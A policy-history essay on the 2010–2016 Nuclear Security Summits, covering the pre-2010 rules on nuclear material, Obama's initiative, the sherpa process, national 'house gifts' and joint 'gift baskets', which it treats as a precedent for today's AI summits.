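# The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010–2016 as a Precedent for AI Summits

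## Nuclear materials and the rules that protected them before 2010

National leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits, in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016), to discuss keeping the materials for nuclear bombs away from terrorists. Around fifty countries took part, and they worked mainly through voluntary pledges, as governments have done at the AI summits since 2023. The nuclear series is over, so we can examine its record to see what it achieved and how much of that the AI summits could hope to repeat.

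### The material for a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium is highly enriched (HEU) when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope U-235, and a higher share makes a bomb easier to build. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) and is not useful for making a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors and can be used in a bomb once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel.

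Producing either material takes a large and costly industry, which no terrorist group has. The later steps are easier, as Laura Holgate, the American official who led the preparations for the summits, explains in an essay for Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). A state wants a weapon that is small, reliable and safe to handle, but a terrorist group could make do with a big, crude device in a truck or a boat, and could skip the testing. Enough design information for such a device is public. The U.S. Department of Energy's brochure *Global Threat Reduction Initiative* puts the amount needed at 25 kilograms of HEU, about the size of a grapefruit, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, about the size of a soda can.

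Small amounts are also hard to find once stolen. In *Securing the Bomb 2008*, a yearly survey from Harvard, Bunn (2008) compares every defence after the theft to looking for needles in haystacks. The emphasis is therefore on guarding the material where it is stored.

Not everyone accepted that nuclear terrorism was a real danger. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) traces how American officials came to accept it. A 1986 US intelligence estimate concluded that sophisticated terrorists could probably set off a nuclear device if they had the material, but would hold back because mass killing would alienate their sympathisers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made it hard to argue that they would hold back. Many officials in other countries still doubted that terrorists could make a bomb at all. Bunn quotes the head of security for Russia's nuclear complex, who in 2002 called this "absolutely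 impossible" even if they had the material. There has been no nuclear terrorist attack to settle the dispute, but Bunn, cited by Tobey, counted 18 documented thefts or losses of plutonium or HEU by 2010. The disagreement affected security because managers who think the threat is imaginary will not spend much on guards.

Much of the material was kept at sites not designed for high security. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which began in the 1950s, the United States supplied research reactors to universities at home and laboratories abroad, and the Soviet Union supplied them to its own allies. These small reactors provide neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, and many ran on HEU. Holgate writes that more than 50 countries at one point held weapons-usable material. By Bunn's count, about 130 research reactors still used HEU in 2008, and some had no more protection than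 a night watchman and a chain-link fence. In November 2007, armed attackers broke into Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

Nuclear security means protecting such places from thieves, smugglers and saboteurs, while nuclear safety means preventing accidents such as the one at Chernobyl. Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to establish that a government is not diverting civilian material to weapons. Its inspectors have a legal right to visit. Their work helps security a little, since a state that keeps exact accounts will notice when something is missing. But the inspectors are there to verify the accounts and have no mandate to judge the fences or the guards.

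### The rules in 2009

By 2009, a government had to consult at least seven instruments to learn its duties. The membership figures below come from the IAEA (2009), except those for the Global Initiative, which come from Bunn.

| Instrument | Year | Members by 2009 | Duties on nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) | 1979 | 141 | Protect civilian material during international transport |
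| Amendment to the CPPNM | 2005 | 26, not yet in force | Protect civilian material and facilities at home as well |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | 2005 | 54 | Punish offenders; make "every effort" to protect material |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | All UN members | Keep "appropriate effective" protection and accounts |
| IAEA recommendations (INFCIRC/225) | 1999 revision | Advisory | None, unless another agreement includes them |
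| Global Partnership | 2002 | G8 and other donors | None; donors pay for projects |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | 2006 | 75 | None; general principles, workshops and exercises |

The CPPNM's negotiators discussed protection inside countries but could not agree on it, and settled for covering material that crossed borders, the retired ambassador Kees Nederlof writes in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues. The September 11 attacks prompted the process that led to the 2005 amendment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. The amendment extended the convention to domestic use, storage and transport and to sabotage of facilities. It also added twelve principles for a national system of protection, including a competent regulator and contingency plans. Bunn complained that it required countries to have rules but did not specify what the rules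 should contain.

The amendment was not in force anyway, because it needed ratification by two thirds of the parties to the CPPNM, which in mid-2009 meant 94 states. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015) lists 24 ratifications by April 5, 2009, the day President Barack Obama proposed a summit. Russia was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had joined. Ten states had joined in the year to June 2009, and at that rate the amendment would have taken roughly seven more years to enter into force. It did so in May 2016, so the summits may not have sped this up.

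The nuclear terrorism convention dealt mainly with criminal law. It required its parties to punish people who unlawfully possessed or used radioactive material or attacked a nuclear facility, but it was vague about how to prevent these crimes.

On paper, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) went furthest. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it bound every member state, whatever treaties that state had signed. The Council had mostly used Chapter VII against particular threats, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a dispute over whether the Council had the authority to impose general duties on all states. The resolution's larger weakness was its wording. It required every state to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection, but Bunn found that four years later nobody had defined what that included.

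The closest thing to a standard was therefore a set of non-binding IAEA recommendations, which divided material into categories and listed measures for each. For the most dangerous category, the IAEA recommended a fence and a locked room, but did not specify how hard the fence should be to get through or whether a padlock that any bolt-cutter could snap was good enough. Bunn judged that a site could follow the recommendations fully and still have "grossly inadequate" security. The United States and several other suppliers of nuclear goods gave the recommendations some indirect force by making compliance a condition of sale.

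Two looser groupings filled some of the gaps between the treaties. The Global Partnership, which the G8 countries founded in 2002, paid for work against weapons of mass destruction, nearly all of it in Russia and Ukraine. Apart from the American share, little of the money went to securing nuclear stockpiles. The Global Initiative, which the United States and Russia co-chaired, included most of the countries with large stocks. Bunn credits it with raising attention to the threat, though its meetings dealt more with policing, radiation detection and emergency response than with locks and guards. Its first exercise, in Madrid in May 2008, was about a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no HEU or plutonium.

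The CPPNM, its amendment and the IAEA's recommendations also did not cover military stocks. Kile, in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, cites an estimate from the end of the summit period that only 17 percent of the world's HEU and plutonium was in civilian use. Still, there was some reason to focus on civilian sites, since they generally had weaker protection than military ones.

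### Why nobody could inspect or enforce

Governments had long agreed that each country was responsible for guarding its own nuclear material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2009* (2009) starts from the premise that responsibility "rests entirely with each State", and the first of the amendment's twelve principles assigns it the same way. One reason, according to Holgate, was that for decades other countries had regarded the five recognised nuclear powers as generally responsible stewards of their material. Another was secrecy, since states are much less willing to show anyone how they guard their plutonium than to show an inspector how much they own.

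The IAEA helped where a government invited it. In the year to mid-2009 it carried out 14 evaluation and advisory missions on nuclear security worldwide. Only three were International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions, which review how well a state protects its nuclear material. The work depended heavily on donations. The agency's Nuclear Security Fund, set up in 2002, paid out about $19 million in 2008. Donors' conditions made it harder for the agency to set its own priorities, and in early 2009 delays in accepting contributions led it to postpone or cancel some activities.

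Under the CPPNM's mild reporting requirement, parties had to inform the IAEA of the laws they used to implement the convention, but Nederlof writes that only a small portion did. The parties had met only once to review the convention, in 1992. Resolution 1540 had its own committee, but Bunn saw no sign that states had used it, the IAEA's security office, or the Global Initiative to work out common standards.

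### Practical work before 2009

Although the law remained limited, a good deal of material was moved. The United States and the Soviet Union each began converting research reactors to less enriched fuel in the late 1970s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Global Cleanout*, the Soviet programme took most of its foreign reactors from 80 percent enrichment down to 36 percent, which is still highly enriched uranium (HEU). The programme stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed.

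The collapse also left nuclear weapons in three new countries, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and large stocks of material under guards whom the state could barely pay. In 1991 the US Congress passed a law by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program, as it became known, bought fences, detectors, storage buildings and training. It also helped the three countries give up their weapons, which left Russia as the only Soviet successor state with a nuclear arsenal.

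Leaders had also held an earlier summit on the subject, in Moscow in 1996. According to the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed it in June 1995 and met some scepticism from the G7 governments. The G7's *Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996) is dated April 20, 1996, and the IAEA's *Text of the Moscow Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996) gives the same year and lists France and Russia as joint chairs, so Holgate's date of 1997 is a mistake. The summit came ten years after Chernobyl, and much of the declaration was about reactor safety, liability and waste. On security, the leaders urged all states to ratify the CPPNM and issued the G7's *Programme for Preventing and Combatting Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Material* (1996), which already mentioned terrorist groups as possible beneficiaries of smuggling.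 The declaration did not commit any country to secure a specific site or remove a specific stock by a set date.

The agreement that Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin reached at Bratislava in 2005 was much more specific. It widened the programme of upgrades at Russian sites and set a deadline of the end of 2008. The two presidents held their officials jointly accountable for meeting it. The NNSA (2008), the US nuclear security agency, also presented its reactor conversions abroad as part of the Bratislava commitment. The later summits would rely on the same mechanism as this bilateral agreement, in which leaders expect a result by a set date and officials have to produce it.

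Tobey reports that by the end of 2008, 52 research reactors in 30 countries had switched from HEU to LEU, nearly two tonnes of weapons-usable material had gone to secure storage in the United States or Russia, and American-funded teams had finished upgrades at 148 Russian sites that stored weapons or material. Tobey was a senior NNSA official from 2006 to 2009, so he is partly describing his own work, but the department's brochure gives similar figures of 63 reactors and 2,112 kilograms for December 2008. Its reactor count is higher at least partly because it includes reactors that closed without converting. The pace also increased, from one reactor in the four and a half years before the Global Threat Reduction Initiative began in 2004 to 24 in the four and a half years after.

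This was about half of the department's target, which was 129 reactors by 2018 and 4,538 kilograms by 2019. Another 78 HEU reactors fell outside the programme because they served defence purposes or had unusual designs. Some of the remaining work depended on new fuel. LEU has less U-235 per gram, so a converted reactor needs denser fuel to perform as before, and no such fuel yet existed for 27 high-performance reactors. Those 27 used about 500 kilograms of HEU a year, half of all civilian consumption.

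Such counts are also a poor measure of how well the guards did their work. The security chief at Seversk, one of Russia's largest plutonium and HEU plants, reported in 2003 that troops there often patrolled with no ammunition in their guns. A Russian specialist put funding for physical protection in 2005 at 30 percent of what was needed. Converting a reactor did not dispose of the uranium already on the site. The reactor at Pelindaba switched to LEU fuel in 2008, but South Africa kept its stock of HEU and declined American help in protecting it.

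Bunn concluded in 2008 that secrecy, complacency, worries about sovereignty and bureaucratic obstacles held the programmes back more than their budgets did. In Washington, President Bush had signed a law requiring a full-time White House official to lead the work, but he had not appointed one. Ten years after the last summit, Holgate similarly argued in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that experts had known what to do, but governments had lacked the political will for decisions that were often hard and expensive. Holgate designed the summits and so had reason to see it that way, but Bunn had reached his conclusion before the first summit.

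## 2009–2010: Obama's initiative, the sherpas and the first summit

In 2006 Bunn and a Harvard colleague, Anthony Wier, proposed that governments secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Barack Obama took up the idea when he ran for president two years later. In *Obama's New Plan to Confront 21st Century Threats*, a fact sheet dated July 16, 2008, his campaign promised that he would lead such an effort and spend an extra $1 billion a year on it. In 2009, "and regularly thereafter", he would convene a summit of leaders from the permanent members of the Security Council and other key countries. He would also appoint a White House official to coordinate the work, a post that Bush had left empty. Gary Samore, who had worked on arms control under President Clinton, became the coordinator.

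In a speech in Prague on April 5, 2009, less than three months after taking office, Obama promised that the United States would hold a nuclear security summit within a year. Most of the speech was about cutting nuclear arsenals and strengthening the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and he reached terrorism only near the end. He called a nuclear bomb in terrorist hands the most urgent danger to the world and set a goal of securing "all vulnerable nuclear material" within four years (Obama, 2009, *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*). He did not define "vulnerable" or say how to tell when the goal had been met.

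Obama had announced the summit without much planning. When Laura Holgate joined the White House staff in August 2009 to design it, she received a thin file labelled "NSS", as she recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits*. She and a few experts from other agencies had about eight months to prepare. They began by asking what result would justify bringing presidents, prime ministers and kings to Washington.

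### Why the White House wanted leaders

A meeting of leaders was an unusual way to deal with such a technical subject, because officials far below the head of government make most decisions about nuclear security. Tobey adds that diplomats usually bring leaders in at the end of a negotiation, to sign a deal or break a deadlock, because if the leaders fail there is nobody more senior to try again.

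A senior American official who attended all four summits gave Tobey six reasons for taking that risk, one of which was Obama's popularity. Pew surveys in 24 countries found that confidence in the American president's handling of world affairs rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009. Foreign leaders wanted to be seen with Obama, and a discussion of nuclear security was, in Tobey's words, "the cover charge". Holgate's team knew that some leaders did not worry much about nuclear terrorism and counted on the president's "star power" to bring them to Washington and get commitments out of them.

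The White House also wanted quick results. Negotiating a treaty or revising an international standard takes years, while a summit could bring results within months, on a schedule that Washington could better control. A summit could also overcome bureaucratic delays, since many reactor conversions, removals of material and security upgrades were already in preparation and lacked only final approval. The official expected that if a leader paid attention to the issue, everyone below the leader would too.

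American officials also wanted heads of government to accept that they could not delegate responsibility for the security of nuclear material, just as the chief executive of a company that holds such material cannot. Finally, they hoped to strengthen bodies such as the IAEA by putting their directors on a platform with presidents.

The summits did less for these last two aims than for the others, at least at first. The Americans tried to write the principle of responsibility into the 2016 communiqué, but other governments would accept only "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility." Many diplomats feared that the summit would compete with the institutions, so Holgate's team had to visit embassies and IAEA meetings to explain that it would not.

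Samore told Tobey that the main value of the summits was to create an "action forcing event", a deadline by which leaders wanted an achievement to show. Unlike Bush and Putin at Bratislava, however, each government in 2010 chose its own task and had no counterpart who shared responsibility for finishing it.

### How the sherpas prepared a summit

A sherpa is the senior official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. The G7 and G20 already used the word, which comes from the guides who take climbers up the Himalayas. Diehl and Humphrey's *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* says that every government invited to Washington had to appoint one. Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, said in PBS's *Summit Wraps With Pact to Secure Stockpiles* that the sherpas were foreign ministers or ambassadors, though Samore, the American sherpa, was neither. According to Holgate, a sherpa needed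 to know what the leader wanted and be able to make the ministries at home deliver it. Each sherpa had deputies, called sous-sherpas, and some delegations also had "yaks".

The sherpas met three times before April 2010, and the sous-sherpas held further meetings. Holgate remembers that the sherpas spent much of their time on logistics, such as speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. As the American sous-sherpa, she led the meetings on substance, where officials negotiated the communiqué, looked for pledges each country might make and heard briefings on the threat. Japan, the Netherlands and other governments also organised conferences to help prepare the text.

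The briefings were necessary because of the old doubts about nuclear terrorism, which Samore and Holgate had encountered when they started work after the Prague speech. On the last evening of the summit, Samore said that the meeting had "really removed that doubt" (White House, *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, 2010). He was too optimistic, since security officials in many countries still thought nuclear theft or sabotage implausible in a survey that Bunn and Eben Harrell published four years later (cited in Tobey).

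*Improving Nuclear Security* (Loukianova, 2015) reports, from an interview with Samore and Holgate, that two points in the communiqué were hard to settle. The first was how nuclear security related to the NPT and its three aims of disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, while non-aligned countries at the summit cared a great deal about disarmament. The White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) covers this in half a sentence, listing the three aims as "shared goals" without naming the treaty. The second point was military material. The communiqué affirms that a state's responsibility extends to "nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons" but does not say what the state should do about them.

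American embassies formally approached governments to seek pledges by single countries, which the Americans called house gifts. Senior officials also called their counterparts to offer technical help or just encouragement. The pledges were voluntary in that a government could refuse, but Holgate writes that many of them came out of this lobbying.

The fixed date also changed what happened inside each government. Leaders needed briefings before spending a day and a half discussing nuclear security, and the officials who wrote them had to find out what was unfinished. Tobey cites Anne Harrington, a deputy administrator of the NNSA, who saw whole bureaucracies become better informed as the briefings moved upwards, because if the leader had to know, the minister did too. Tobey imagines a leader telling a subordinate that he is going to see Obama and wants no embarrassing incidents. Samore said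 this pressure produced decisions on projects that had been "lingering for years".

The leaders' officials had done most of the bargaining before the leaders arrived. Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says in *Nuclear Security Summits* that this was true of the whole series and that the leaders at the 2016 summit had only a few hours together to discuss nuclear security. Rohlfing also values the personal contacts that the officials made. The sherpas planned to keep meeting after the Washington summit, about every six months, to check progress. Samore expected the first of these meetings to take place in Buenos Aires by the end of 2010.

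### Washington, April 2010

Forty-seven countries took part in the summit on April 12 and 13. Thirty-eight sent their head of state or government, and the others sent deputies or ministers. The heads of the UN, the IAEA and the European Council also came. No American president had called together so many leaders since the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations in 1945.

Samore described the programme in the White House's *Press Briefing to Preview The Nuclear Security Summit*. The leaders would discuss the threat over dinner on the first evening. The next day they would have two hours on what each country could do at home, a lunch about the IAEA, and two hours on treaties and other international measures. Obama wanted a conversation instead of a series of national speeches. There was also too little time for speeches, since ten minutes for each of the 50 people at the table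 would have taken more than eight hours.

At the dinner, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, suggested an international tribunal for state officials who give nuclear help to terrorists. The leaders had what Samore called a very lively discussion but did not agree. Obama summed up by calling the idea interesting, and the leaders left it for the experts to consider before the next summit. Leaders could discuss an idea that the sherpas had not prepared, but they were unlikely to reach a decision on it.

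A week after the summit, Young and Dalnoki-Veress (2010) saw two clear aims behind it: agreement on how serious the threat was, and specific national pledges. The communiqué served the first aim. In it, the leaders recognised nuclear terrorism as one of the most challenging threats to international security and endorsed Obama's goal of securing all vulnerable material in four years. The deadline fell in 2013 if counted from the Prague speech a year earlier, or in 2014 if counted from the summit.

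The governments also agreed on a Work Plan, which listed steps such as ratifying treaties, carrying out Resolution 1540, converting reactors and training staff. Samore joked that the president did not want "gauzy" documents, so his team produced "geeky" ones. But in the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, the governments made only a "political commitment" to carry out the applicable parts "on a voluntary basis".

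At the closing briefing, a reporter asked why phrases like "where appropriate" appeared throughout the text. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, answered that countries had different tasks, since some needed to ship out uranium and others needed new security standards. Samore said more bluntly that governments guarded their freedom of action in this area and that a regime that could compel them was "not attainable".

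Republican Senator Jon Kyl complained that the communiqué was nonbinding and largely restated current policy. He was mostly right about the joint documents. Diehl and Humphrey, who were more sympathetic to the summit, also observed that all the conventions and initiatives in the Work Plan already existed.

The house gifts were the main novelty. Samore said that "almost every country" had brought something new. But the official Nuclear Security Summit website lists only 32 countries, with more than 70 pledges, so about a third of the participants brought nothing that the organisers counted.

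The pledges were also uneven. The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) lists them by country, and some entries describe things governments had already done. Egypt and Malaysia, for example, had passed their new laws before the leaders met. Argentina, Australia and Germany were only "moving toward" ratifying treaties, and Kazakhstan was "considering" a training centre.

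Other pledges involved money or outside scrutiny. Britain promised $6 million to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, nearly a third of what the fund had paid out in 2008. Finland, France and Britain each invited an IPPAS mission, together matching the number the IAEA had carried out in the year to mid-2009. The United States promised a review of its own. Holgate told reporters that governments had often seen these reviews as aid for countries with weak security, and that it was useful for countries with advanced nuclear industries to ask for them too.

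It is hard to tell how much of this the summit caused. In Chile, for example, an American team packed up the country's last 18 kilograms of HEU in February 2010, and the US Department of Energy timed the announcement for the run-up to the summit. But the department had been removing HEU from other countries for years, including Romania, Taiwan and Libya in the previous twelve months. Chile's uranium might well have left at about the same time without a summit.

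The summit more plausibly influenced the plutonium agreement between the United States and Russia. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each of weapons-grade plutonium, but they took ten years to settle the details. Their foreign ministers signed the protocol that did so during the summit. Samore, who had worked on the original agreement, attributed this to Obama's attention to the subject and better relations with Moscow. Even then, nobody expected disposal to begin before 2018.

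Tobey explains that governments were willing to make such promises individually because a country that guards its nuclear material better becomes somewhat safer even if no other country acts, and it does not fall behind its rivals. In arms control, trade and carbon emissions, by contrast, a country that acts alone can lose security or competitiveness. House gifts therefore did not need a collective bargain, but somebody did have to check on them, and at later summits countries presented progress reports on their promises. Samore predicted that governments would want to bring "bigger and better house gifts" in 2012, and at Seoul they added gift baskets, which were joint pledges by groups of states.

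### Ukraine's uranium

The best-known house gift came from Ukraine, which still had Soviet-era HEU at research sites. The United States had been negotiating for more than ten years to have it moved to more secure facilities in Russia. On the first day of the summit, Ukraine announced that it would give up the uranium. Diehl and Humphrey put the amounts at about 107 kilograms of HEU and 56 kilograms of spent fuel. At the Department of Energy's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb, the HEU alone was enough for about four bombs.

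Meeting Obama was probably part of the attraction. Three days before the summit, White House officials listed the leaders he would meet one to one, and the Ukrainian president, Viktor Yanukovych, was not among them. Obama met him on April 12, the day of the announcement. This fits Holgate's account of how her team used the president's popularity, though it does not prove that the meeting was a reward.

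The pledge was also unusually precise. Ukraine promised to remove all its HEU by the next summit, and half of it by the end of 2010. Diehl and Humphrey give a slightly later deadline, the end of 2012. Anyone could check whether the material had left, and the halfway target would expose a delay early. A promise to guard a site better would have been much harder to verify from outside.

Ukraine kept its promise within two years, after a decade of talks had not achieved the uranium's removal. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, only days before the leaders met in Seoul, which suggests that the summit date mattered. However, the earlier talks had helped prepare for the removal, and the plan also relied on Russia to take the uranium and on an American programme with experience in moving it. The summit gave the Ukrainian government a reason to decide, but it could not have supplied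 these other conditions at such short notice.

### The cost of depending on one president

Obama's popularity had launched the summits, so they were bound to be seen as his project. Tobey concludes that Obama's personal appeal, "an asset at the outset, became a liability in the end". Russia stayed away from the last summit, in 2016, and Tobey thinks that Putin's difficult relationship with Obama may have been one of the reasons, alongside the conflict over Ukraine and Russian complaints about how the Americans ran the process.

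Leaders also grew tired of attending. In 2015 Werner Bauwens, Belgium's sherpa, spoke of "summit fatigue" and compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." Tobey attributes the fatigue to the summits' design. Leaders keep attending G7 meetings because the agenda changes with events, but the nuclear summits brought them together every two years on one narrow subject. The meetings were also so large that each leader had little chance to speak.

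The number of pledges gives some idea of when the fatigue set in. Tobey counts more than 70 new national commitments in 2010, more than 100 at each of the next two summits and only about 12 in 2016, though he warns that new commitments can be hard to tell from work already under way. Loukianova heard complaints of fatigue before the 2014 summit, but these figures suggest that it had not yet stopped governments from making pledges. The drop in 2016 may also have had other causes. Governments had already taken many of the easy steps, and leaders would not have to report on new promises at another summit.

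Moving the summits to other countries helped to some extent. Obama announced in Washington that South Korea would host in 2012, and the Netherlands followed in 2014. Each host brought its own concerns. In 2010 the Americans had deliberately focused on HEU and plutonium and given little attention to dirty bombs. South Korea had no weapons-usable material, so its government gave much more attention to the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it also added the link between nuclear safety and security to the agenda. The Dutch pressed for limits on plutonium stocks and invited industry and civil society representatives to brief the sherpas. They also had the leaders work through a radiological incident scenario, which was livelier than speeches.

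But the series remained an American one in important ways. Both other hosts were close allies of the United States, and American programmes provided most of the world's nuclear security assistance. Above all, the United States decided how long the series would last. Governments were preparing the summit in The Hague as the last one until Obama announced in Berlin in June 2013 that the United States would host another in 2016, and the Dutch organisers had to adjust.

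Tobey doubts that the experience will be repeated. In his view it required an urgent problem that threatened every country, a new American president who was both committed to the subject and extraordinarily popular, and a ready list of useful things to do. The president's popularity was luck, but the list existed because specialists had spent nearly two decades working on reactors, fences and fuel before the leaders met. Anyone who wants to use a summit to force action on another subject would need similar preparation. For nuclear security itself, Tobey recommended a lighter arrangement in which leaders would review progress every four years on the margins of a G20 summit, which most of the important leaders would attend anyway.

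## 2012–2014: joint pledges by groups of states

The house gifts of 2010 were pledges that a single government could carry out, but some of the remaining work needed several governments. A new reactor fuel, for example, might require uranium from one country, a factory in another and a test reactor in a third. At the Seoul summit in March 2012, groups of countries began to make joint pledges as well, which diplomats called gift baskets.

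### How governments made a gift basket

Any participant could propose a basket on any part of nuclear security. The only real requirement was that other countries sign it, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016), the last in a series of reviews from two Washington research groups. The sherpas set aside time at their planning meetings for governments to present drafts, hear comments and recruit signatories, though much of the recruiting happened outside those meetings.

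Britain's basket on information security grew in this way. Cann, Davenport and Williams (2014), in an earlier review with the same title, report that Britain kept the statement open to new signatories after Seoul and that Israel joined in 2013. At a sherpa meeting in Bangkok in January 2014, Belgium and Romania said they would also sign, and the signatories agreed on how to report on their work at The Hague two months later.

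Every government had to accept the whole communiqué, which officials spent months refining, so one objector could weaken a commitment for everybody. A government that disliked a joint pledge, or "gift basket", could decline to sign it. A European official told Arms Control Today that the communiqué had required compromise, while the baskets "allowed countries to go beyond the least common denominator" (*Summit 'Gift Baskets' Seen As Key*, 2014). One basket could also fail without holding up the others, as in 2014, when the Global Partnership could not issue a new one because Russia had intervened in Ukraine and lost its place in the G8.

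The arrangement also let governments lead on subjects they cared about. Jordan led the basket on smuggling, Indonesia on legislation, Japan on transport and Italy on training centres.

Davenport (2024), in *Nuclear Disarmament Summits*, counts 13 gift baskets in Seoul, 14 in The Hague and 18 in Washington in 2016, for a total of 45. The official Washington list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets* (2016), has 21 entries, but one is an appendix and two are collections of practice guides, so 18 is right. Seventeen of the 45 were new versions of earlier baskets, which leaves 28 different subjects.

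The smallest baskets had three signatories, and the largest of 2012 and 2014 had 35. In 2016, a basket on continuing the work after the summits had 40 signatories. Participation grew from 42 of the 53 countries in 2012 to 46 in 2014, and by the end 51 had signed at least one basket.

### Reactor fuel and medical isotopes

One of the most precise Seoul baskets came from Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States. They wanted to develop the dense LEU fuel that high-performance research reactors still lacked. The four countries chose an alloy of uranium and molybdenum and divided the work into steps:

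1. The United States would send South Korea about 110 kilograms of LEU, and a Korean institute would turn it into 100 kilograms of fine alloy powder.
2. South Korea would pass the powder to the French company AREVA-CERCA, which would make fuel from it.
3. France and Belgium would test the fuel in their own high-performance reactors.
4. Experts would assess the results, and the four governments would share what they had learned with other countries that had HEU reactors to convert.

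By September 2013 South Korea had delivered the powder and told an IAEA conference that the technology could help to replace HEU as early as 2016. Then a fuel test failed, a technical problem that the governments could not resolve by agreement. In the next review in the series, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015) found that the partners were preparing to test very small plates before they tried larger ones again. Germany had joined by then, and South Korea had agreed to supply more powder free of charge.

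In a second basket, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States promised to support the conversion of European plants that made the medical isotope molybdenum-99 to processes without HEU by 2015, subject to approval by regulators. Hospitals use molybdenum-99 in millions of diagnostic procedures a year. Producers make it by irradiating small pieces of uranium, called targets, which at the time were mostly HEU. The four governments controlled most of what the conversion required. A Belgian and a Dutch plant together supplied about half the world's molybdenum-99, French firms made the plants' targets, and the United States supplied the uranium.

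In early 2015 Belgian officials said their plant was on schedule, but the Dutch plant had slipped to 2017 at the earliest. Shortly before the Netherlands hosted the 2014 summit, a group at the University of Texas had publicised the Dutch delay and blamed the plant's operator, saying it had refused American money and technical help. Dutch and American officials denied this and said the causes were technical. The United States had promised to keep patients supplied until the conversion was complete, and in late 2013 the NNSA asked to raise its HEU exports to Europe for 2014 from 6.2 to 13.5 kilograms.

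The signatories did not reissue the isotope basket in 2014, when doing so would have required them to explain the delay. Critics could still cite the original pledge because it set a date. The United States also had a stronger means of pressure than the basket, since it planned under a 2013 law to phase out HEU exports for isotope production by 2020.

### Two baskets with published reports

Jordan's joint pledge on nuclear smuggling began with 19 signatories in 2012, and the Netherlands became the twentieth in 2014. Most of the text listed which countries had acted since the first summit and which promised to act before the next one, under headings such as national capacity, legislation and information sharing. In 2012, for instance, all 19 said they had improved their capacity to investigate or detect smuggling, and 16 promised to do more within two years, so readers could identify the three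 that had not.

In 2014, some governments reported substantial work. Jordan had set up a counter-smuggling team that brought together the armed forces, intelligence, customs and the nuclear regulator, and had invited all the signatories to a workshop at the Dead Sea. Lithuania had created a permanent group to coordinate 13 institutions. The United States had given $2.4 million to a new INTERPOL unit on radiological and nuclear terrorism. Davenport thinks the open lists encouraged governments to meet their obligations, because every signatory reported specific actions.

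This test was fairly easy to pass. The signatories counted new laws, regulations, guidance and policies under one heading, so a country that had revised a guidance document was counted the same way as one that had rewritten its criminal code. Readers could see which countries had acted, but not whether smugglers had become more likely to be caught.

Britain designed its information-security basket to be a little more exact. It covered knowledge a thief or saboteur could use, such as how a site guards its uranium or how its control systems work. The 31 original signatories agreed to work in four areas: national measures, security culture, cooperation with industry and other stakeholders, and cooperation with international organisations. They also listed 13 voluntary actions a government might take, such as applying the IAEA's guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities and exchanging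 good practice with industry.

Before the Hague summit, Britain surveyed the signatories, and the 2014 statement included an annex showing which actions each country had completed and which were still under way. Australia and the Netherlands, for example, had added cyberattacks to their official descriptions of the threats that nuclear sites must be able to withstand. Hungary had written guidelines for protecting information systems, and the IAEA singled out these guidelines as good practice.

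According to Davenport, this accounting shows a high completion rate. However, only 21 countries and the European Union reported, so at least ten of the 31 original signatories are missing from the annex. The rate covers only the governments that reported, and those that had done little had the most reason not to report.

Even so, the two baskets achieved comparable reporting, which the summit as a whole had refused. At an early planning meeting for Seoul, governments had rejected a common template for progress reports, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. More than 90 percent later submitted national reports, but in whatever form they liked. Jordan and Britain could ask for comparable answers because they asked only countries that had volunteered. In 2016, 17 countries went further and produced their own reporting template as a gift basket.

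### Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation

The three governments that hosted summits, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, sponsored the most ambitious basket of 2014. Thirty-five of the 53 participants signed it, under the title Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation. Most other baskets dealt with one technical subject, but this one covered a country's whole system for protecting nuclear and radioactive material. The signatories made four commitments:

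- They subscribed to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, a short document on the aims and essential elements of a national system.
- They promised to "meet the intent" of the IAEA's more detailed recommendations on nuclear material, radioactive material and material that has escaped official control, and of its code of conduct on radioactive sources.
- They promised to keep improving by assessing themselves, periodically hosting outside reviews such as IPPAS missions, and acting on what the reviewers recommended.
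- They promised to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security were "demonstrably competent".

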